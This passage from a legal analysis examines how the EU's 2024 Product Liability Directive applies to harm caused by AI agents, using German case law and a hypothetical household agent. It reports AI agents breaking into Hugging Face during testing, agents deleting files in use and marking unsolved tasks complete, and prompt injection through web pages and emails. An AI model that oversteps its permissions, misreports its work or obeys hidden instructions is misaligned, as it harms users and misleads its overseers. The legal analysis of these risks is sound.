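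The letter's own examples are an insurance customer who suffers discrimination and a welfare claimant who wrongly loses benefits. Neither has suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers, so treating every deployer as a manufacturer would not help them unless lawmakers also extended the list of covered damage.

By contrast, a patient physically injured by a hospital's defective AI system can sue the system's manufacturer for the whole loss, even if the hospital was careless too, because Article 13 does not let a third party's conduct reduce the manufacturer's liability. If the system was sound and the hospital used it badly, the patient has only a claim under national fault law, not a no-fault claim under the directive, and still faces the difficulties of proof that the letter describes.

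### Free and open-source models

Article 2(2) excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Recital 14 describes this as software whose source code is openly shared and which anyone may use, change and redistribute. Publishing it on an open repository does not by itself count as commercial activity, but supplying it for a price does, as does supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

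A volunteer who publishes a model for free is therefore not liable. If a start-up builds a paid agent on that model, the start-up is liable for the agent's defects, including those that come entirely from the model (Recital 15). As long as the start-up can pay, the volunteer's exemption doesn't reduce the victim's compensation. But someone who downloads the model and builds their own agent at home has no manufacturer to sue.

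The position is much less clear when a company releases a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) for anyone to download for free. Free supply can still be commercial, and recital 26 gives the example of products handed out in a sponsoring campaign. A claimant could say that free weights advertise the company's paid services. The company could reply that it took neither money nor personal data, the two signs of commercial supply in recital 14. The directive does not define "commercial activity", so a court would have to decide how much an indirect business benefit counts.

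The company also has to show that its release is open-source software. Weights are not source code, and many companies publish them without the training code or data, or under licences that forbid some uses. Such restrictions do not fit recital 14, which requires that anyone be free to run and modify the software. The AI Act offers the company some support, because public weights, a free licence and information about the model are enough for its open-source model exemption. But that exemption concerns regulatory duties, and courts need not apply the same test to compensation claims.

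The company might instead argue that the weights are not a product. Recital 13 excludes information and "the mere source code of software", and weights are a file of numbers that does nothing until a program runs it. This argument may work for weights supplied alone, but it is less convincing if the company supplies them with everything needed to run an agent.

### Harm during testing

According to Soares, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, in one of several testing incidents that AI companies have reported themselves. The Commission is looking into incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) calls this the AI Act's first enforcement test.

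Hugging Face has no claim under the directive because it is a company, and the incident happened before the new rules began to apply. Even if a test in 2027 destroyed a private person's files, the manufacturer could avoid liability under Article 11(1)(a) by proving that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service.

An agent that has never left the laboratory has probably not been placed on the market, since nobody has supplied it. Whether it has been put into service is less certain. The directive defines "putting into service" as the first use of a product in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, and Article 4(10) counts companies that develop products for their own use as manufacturers. Unlike the AI Act's definition of the same phrase, the directive's does not require use for the system's "intended purpose", so a claimant could argue that a commercial developer's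 test is already a use.

The developer would answer that a product still being tested has not yet been put into service. Recital 26 supports this to some extent, because its examples are lifts, machinery and medical devices, which people normally start using once they are finished. That seems the more natural reading for a closed experiment, but it is far less persuasive for an unreleased agent that the company's staff already use every day to write code.

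The answer could change if the developer was testing a model that it already sold. The victim could argue that the product was on the market, and the parties would then dispute whether the test version was a different product. The answer also depends on location, because the first use must be in the EU. An agent that runs on American servers and breaks into a computer in Lyon is arguably in use in both places, but no court has ruled on this.

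Victims of a test can still sue for negligence under national law. Fault may be easier to prove than usual, because a company that gives a hacking agent an internet connection and inadequate barriers has made an ordinary, recognisable mistake. Hugging Face could also bring such a claim.

### What members of Parliament want

These incidents revived the argument over a separate AI liability law. In the debate of 22 October 2026, Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal of the AI liability proposal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring it back, Stanciuc reports. Brando Benifei and Axel Voss had already asked the Commission to update the proposal and include it in a digital simplification package, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei*. Soares reports that Benifei is concerned that victims still struggle to prove fault and causation,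 particularly when AI systems make decisions autonomously.

Bringing back the old proposal would help companies such as Hugging Face, which it would have covered. It would not satisfy the open letter's signatories, because claimants would still have to prove fault.

Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, wants a liability act that covers the testing and development of AI. She told Parliament that when a phone charger explodes, people call it "cheap, dangerous junk" and hold its manufacturer liable. The 2024 directive already treats the maker of an AI agent on sale like the maker of a charger, so the comparison proves less about those agents than she suggests. Her proposal would add the most protection for harms from agents that are not yet on sale.

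Stanciuc notes that OpenAI's Sam Altman has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, told Jahangir that members of Parliament think neither the public nor European businesses are fully protected when large AI companies run harmful experiments. A court could better protect the public by treating a test as "putting into service", but it could not do the same for businesses.

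## When is an agent's unexpected act a defect?

Suppose an owner asks a household agent to cut the electricity bill, and it switches off a full freezer, spoiling €400 worth of food. The food is property, the agent is a product and its maker is easy to find, but the owner still has to prove that the agent was defective. The 2024 directive's requirements for this can be read in two ways.

On one reading, the act itself proves the defect, because people are entitled to expect that an agent won't ruin their food. On the other, the owner has to show that the agent as a whole was less safe than people are entitled to expect. An agent that makes such a mistake very rarely might then be safe enough, and the owner would get no compensation.

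Recital 32, on harm from unexpected behaviour, is the best support for the first reading, that every harmful act proves a defect. But the recital is about how manufacturers design their software, and Article 7 lists the ability to learn as only one of several circumstances for courts to weigh. Under the first reading, courts would have no reason to weigh any of them.

German case law also points to the second reading. In *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät* (2013), the Bundesgerichtshof, Germany's highest civil court, considered an under-sink water heater that exploded and injured its owner. The appeal court had treated even a theoretical possibility of explosion as a defect. The Bundesgerichtshof disagreed, because nobody can demand that every product be absolutely safe in every situation.

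So the second reading is more likely to prevail, but a court that adopts it has to decide what to compare the agent with.

### Humans, other agents or an error rate

Suppose that over a million household tasks, the agent makes 10 harmful errors, people make 100, and the best rival agent makes two.

A court could ask what a careful person would have done. A careful person wouldn't turn off a full freezer to save electricity, so an agent that did would fail this test. But agents and people make different mistakes. An agent may never leave the freezer door open, as a person might, but occasionally misunderstand what its owner wants. If courts treated every mistake that no human would make as a defect, they would find this agent defective even if it did much less damage than a person.

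Comparing the agent's error rate with people's can be too lenient. The agent is ten times safer than people, so it would pass even if its maker could have prevented all ten errors by having it ask for confirmation. Article 7 doesn't mention human performance. Courts can consider it, since they must consider all the circumstances, but the public may reasonably expect more of a machine than of a person, as it does when a pocket calculator does arithmetic.

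Although the agent compares poorly with its best rival, Article 7(3) prevents a court from finding it defective solely because a better product exists or because its maker later issued an improved version. Without this rule, every agent except the market leader could be defective. Comparing agents can also be too lenient, because a fault they all share, such as a tendency to switch off freezers, would not make any of them stand out.

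The overall error rate fits Article 7 better, because the article concerns the safety that the public at large may expect. But someone has to decide which tasks to count. Suppose that only 1,000 of the million tasks involve saving energy and that eight of the ten errors occur in them. The agent then errs in one energy-saving task in 125. If people's error rate is the same for all tasks, the agent errs 80 times as often as they do at the job its owner gave it. The maker will cite the overall rate, and the owner will cite the energy-saving rate if they can get the data. Both rates also ignore how serious each error is, so a spoiled dinner counts as much as a house fire.

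A German airbag case suggests a way to use all three comparisons. The Bundesgerichtshof's *Zur Haftung eines Fahrzeugherstellers für die Fehlauslösung von Airbags* (2009) concerned a BMW whose side airbags went off without a crash. The driver said a pothole or the unpaved edge of the road had triggered them, and that they had injured an artery in his neck, causing a stroke. The lower courts dismissed his claim. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back without deciding whether the car was defective, but it explained how to judge a design.

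A manufacturer must take the reasonable safety measures that the latest science and technology make possible. The greater the danger, the more the manufacturer must do, though cost also matters. Following industry practice isn't enough. But a safer alternative normally counts only once it is ready for mass production. If nobody can eliminate the danger, the court must weigh the product's risks against its benefits and decide whether it should be on sale at all.

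Under this approach, the freezer's owner could argue that a confirmation step was available, inexpensive and likely to have saved the food. If the rival agent has such a step, its record helps to show that the safeguard works, while the error rate helps to show how necessary it was for the first agent.

This seems the most workable test, but it is close to a negligence test. The Bundesgerichtshof said that the safety that people may expect generally depends on the same objective standards as a manufacturer's duties under fault-based law. The court was applying the German law that implemented the 1985 directive, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret Article 7 of the new directive differently.

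Under recital 31, a warning does not make an otherwise defective product safe, so makers can't fix a defective agent with a notice that "agents can make mistakes".

### Whether "obvious malfunction" avoids the comparison

The presumption for obvious malfunctions in Article 10(2)(c) seems to make it easier to prove a defect. When a glass bottle explodes, it doesn't matter how many other bottles stayed intact. An agent that switches off the freezer when its owner asks it to dim the lights is a similar case.

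The agent that was told to save electricity is harder to classify, because it did save electricity. A court would have to decide whether its function was only to save electricity or to do so without damaging anything. Most owners would say the latter, but the malfunction may not be "obvious" if a court must first decide what the agent's function was.

Even if the owner succeeds, the maker can try to rebut the presumption by citing the agent's excellent overall record. The parties would then argue about benchmarks again, but with the burden of proof on the maker. A court should be wary of the maker's argument, since a bottling company could hardly defend an exploding bottle by pointing to the ones that didn't explode.

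In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) expects courts to apply the presumption very unevenly because it leaves so much to the individual judge. The water heater's explosion, for example, looks like an obvious malfunction, but the owner had installed the heater himself, the instructions recommended a qualified installer, and the experts could not establish the cause. The presumption would depend on whether the court considered his installation a reasonably foreseeable use.

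### Defects that nobody could have discovered

Even if the owner proves a defect, the maker may escape liability under the development-risk defence in Article 11(1)(e) by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect.

The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The test in British law was whether a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered the defect". The Commission argued that this turned no-fault liability into liability for negligence. It lost because it had not shown that British courts would apply the law in a way that conflicted with the 1985 directive.

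But the Court interpreted the defence narrowly. The standard is the most advanced knowledge in existence, regardless of what the producer knew or what its industry normally did. The only concession to producers is that the knowledge must have been accessible. The European Union adopted the same approach in recital 52 of the 2024 directive.

An agent's maker therefore can't rely on its own ignorance, and passing a safety test may not help much either. The water heater had a German safety mark, and an inspector had found nothing wrong in a spot check. The Bundesgerichtshof held that this evidence did not prove the danger was undiscoverable.

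It is harder to decide how specifically to describe the defect. The maker of the household agent could argue that nobody could have discovered that this version would switch off a freezer in response to this request. That may be true, since nobody can test every possible request. The owner could reply that everyone knew agents sometimes pursue a goal in ways their users don't want.

German law favours the owner. In *Heißwasser-Untertischgerät*, the Bundesgerichtshof restated a test it had used in the airbag case. The maker must show that nobody could have recognised the general risk of the chosen design, not just that nobody could have found the particular fault. A company that knows its agents misbehave unpredictably would usually fail this test.

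Taken to its extreme, though, the test would abolish the defence. Every drug company knows that a new medicine may have unknown side effects, and if that general knowledge were enough to defeat the defence, no side effect would count as undiscoverable. A sensible compromise is to ask whether anyone knew about the specific type of failure.

Much of that knowledge about agents is already public. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) gives examples such as an agent that deletes files still in use because they match the word "old", and one that marks a task as complete without solving it. The freezer case resembles the deleted files, because in both the agent follows the wording of an instruction but not its purpose. A company that releases an agent in 2027 could not plausibly call this type of failure undiscoverable.

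The defence is more likely to succeed when agents from several companies interact. Syed and colleagues note that interacting agents can behave in ways that nobody could predict from studying each one alone. The maker would still have to persuade the court that this warning was too vague to defeat the defence.

Makers also can't use the defence for flaws they know about but can't fix. In Germany, the defence doesn't cover manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its intended design. The Bundesgerichtshof decided this in a 1995 case about mineral water, summarised in HVBG's *Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte* (1996). The limit on manufacturing defects will seldom matter for agents, because copies of the same version normally share the same flaws, but it could matter if one customer received a corrupted copy.

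Under the 1985 directive, only knowledge at the time of release mattered. The 2024 directive adds the period in which the manufacturer controls the product. For example, a company might release an agent in January 2027 and keep updating it. In March 2028 researchers report a new type of failure, and in June that failure injures someone. The company could use the defence that the defect was undiscoverable if only the knowledge of January 2027 counted, but not if the knowledge of March 2028 counts too.

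Article 11 refers to the time of release "or" the period of control, so the company might argue that it can choose either one. Recital 52 mentions only the period of control, which suggests that it can't. The directive doesn't address the case where researchers discover the failure after the accident but while the company still controls the agent. Holding that discovery against the company would be unfair, and a court probably wouldn't do it.

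Article 18 allows states to exclude the development-risk defence, as Finland does. Under the 1985 directive, Luxembourg also excluded it for all products, Spain for food and medicines, and France for products derived from the human body. States can keep such rules if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026.

A new exclusion must be proportionate, limited to specific categories of products, and justified by a public interest such as health. The government also has to wait up to six months for the Commission's opinion. It might be able to justify an exclusion for agents that control medical equipment, but one for all software would be much harder to defend.

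### When an agent only gives advice

Recital 13 excludes information from the definition of a product, so makers of agents that give harmful advice may argue that the directive does not apply.

They would cite the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-65/20 KRONE* (2021). An Austrian newspaper had published inaccurate health advice, and a reader who followed it was hurt. According to Courthouse News, the columnist had told readers to leave horseradish on their skin for hours. The Court held that the article was not a defective product because the newspaper was only the medium for the advice and was not itself unsafe.

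A health agent that controls a dispenser and releases the wrong dose of a medicine falls more clearly within the directive than one that recommends the wrong dose to a patient, who then takes it. This is because recital 13 describes software as capable of causing damage "through its execution". The directive also treats the digital files that control 3D printers as products, although it excludes e-books.

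An agent that only recommends a dose is a harder case. Its maker can say that the patient acted on information, just like the newspaper's reader. The patient can answer that the software produces the advice itself, rather than carrying someone else's words as a newspaper carries a columnist's, so bad advice may result from bad design. Recital 17 slightly supports the patient, because it allows the supply of traffic data to count as part of a navigation system even though traffic data is information. The patient's argument is reasonable, and stronger against an app sold to calculate doses than against a general-purpose assistant.

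Bertolini raises another obstacle, arguing that diagnostic software that overlooks a lesion performs badly but isn't unsafe, whereas a scanner that short-circuits and hurts the patient is. This distinction seems too sharp, since poor performance can clearly also be a safety problem. A smoke alarm that fails to sound also just performs badly, but Article 7 requires courts to consider such a failure when a product's very purpose is to prevent damage. It is debatable whether diagnostic software has that purpose.

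Many agents fall in between, proposing a step and carrying it out once the user clicks "approve". The agent still performs the harmful act, so *KRONE* gives its maker only a weak defence. The click is more relevant to whether the user was careless.

### Hackers and careless users

Attackers can hide instructions in the web pages and emails that agents read. Syed and colleagues describe a test of 30 agents in which such attacks succeeded about a quarter of the time against an agent based on GPT-4. That model is now old, but the weakness is well known, so a maker would struggle to argue that it could not have been discovered.

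If a defective agent follows an attacker's instruction and deletes its owner's photos, the maker owes full compensation under Article 13, even though the attacker shares the blame. Recital 55 specifically mentions third parties who exploit a security weakness. The maker can then pursue the attacker under national law, if it can find them.

The owner still has to show that the weakness made the agent less safe than the public may expect. An agent that obeys any stranger's email would fall short of that standard. One that resists all but extraordinarily sophisticated attacks might meet it, in which case the owner would get no compensation under the directive.

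If the owner carelessly skipped a security update, a court can reduce or refuse compensation, but the directive has no formula for the reduction. If a court put 30% of the blame on the owner for a €10,000 loss, the maker would pay €7,000, even if a hacker was also involved.

An owner who approves 40 harmless requests from an agent in a row may not read the next one. The maker will argue that the owner was negligent, but recital 31 treats lapses of concentration as foreseeable, at least for people using machinery. An agent that asks for approval so often that people stop reading the requests may itself be badly designed. The maker has a much better argument if the agent clearly warned that it was about to delete the only copy of the owner's photos and the owner approved the deletion anyway.

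### Whether another rule would work better

Bertolini thinks the directive is the wrong main instrument for AI. Claimants still have to argue about defects, which he considers close to arguing about fault, and makers keep the development-risk defence. He expects the new evidence rules to make lawsuits more expensive, partly because a company can overwhelm a claimant with documents. He also finds the presumption for excessively difficult cases so vague that one court might hold the maker liable almost automatically while another rejects the same claim.

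Part of his evidence is that only 798 product liability cases reached the courts in 25 member states between 2000 and 2016, although that count leaves out claims that the parties settled.

Under one proposal, each high-risk AI system would have a single liable operator, the business that controls the system and benefits from it. The victim would not have to prove a defect. The operator could avoid liability only in cases of force majeure (an extraordinary outside event) or perhaps if the victim had been totally reckless. The operator could insure itself, raise its prices and recover money from whoever caused the problem.

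Bertolini insists on a single operator because it is often unclear what went wrong. He imagines a driver with a bionic arm who dies in a crash. The cause might be the driver's mistake, a misread nerve signal or poor maintenance. Holding several companies jointly liable doesn't help if nobody can show that any of them was responsible.

He is less worried that such a rule would weaken incentives for safety, because he thinks regulation and reputation matter more than liability. He points out that accidents did not increase after the United States shielded makers of small aircraft from product liability claims. But that law protects makers only once an aircraft is 18 years old, so the accident record is weak evidence about how companies design new products.

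The main objection to Bertolini's rule is that, without the concept of a defect, courts need another way to distinguish harm caused by the system from bad luck. If a surgical robot performs a risky operation correctly and the patient dies, either the operator pays anyway or the court has to decide whether the robot should have done better, which would reopen much of the argument about defects. The rule also wouldn't help the owner of the freezer unless the law classed the household agent as high-risk.

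In September 2024, Parliament's research service published an impact study on the AI liability proposal that recommended a broader regulation on liability for software in general. The regulation would apply directly, without 27 national laws, and courts would not have to decide which programs count as AI. But it would overlap with the 2024 directive, and governments that resisted the narrower proposal would be unlikely to support this one.

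Not all scholars want to replace the directive's approach. Bertolini names the German law professor Gerhard Wagner as disagreeing with him about how little the reform changed and about whether strict operator liability would be simpler. There is a good case for keeping the concept of a defect, because it lets courts apply the same test to an agent, a car and a water heater, and spares companies from paying for every bad outcome. The main drawback is that a defect is expensive to prove, and someone who has lost €400 worth of food is unlikely to hire an expert to argue about error rates.
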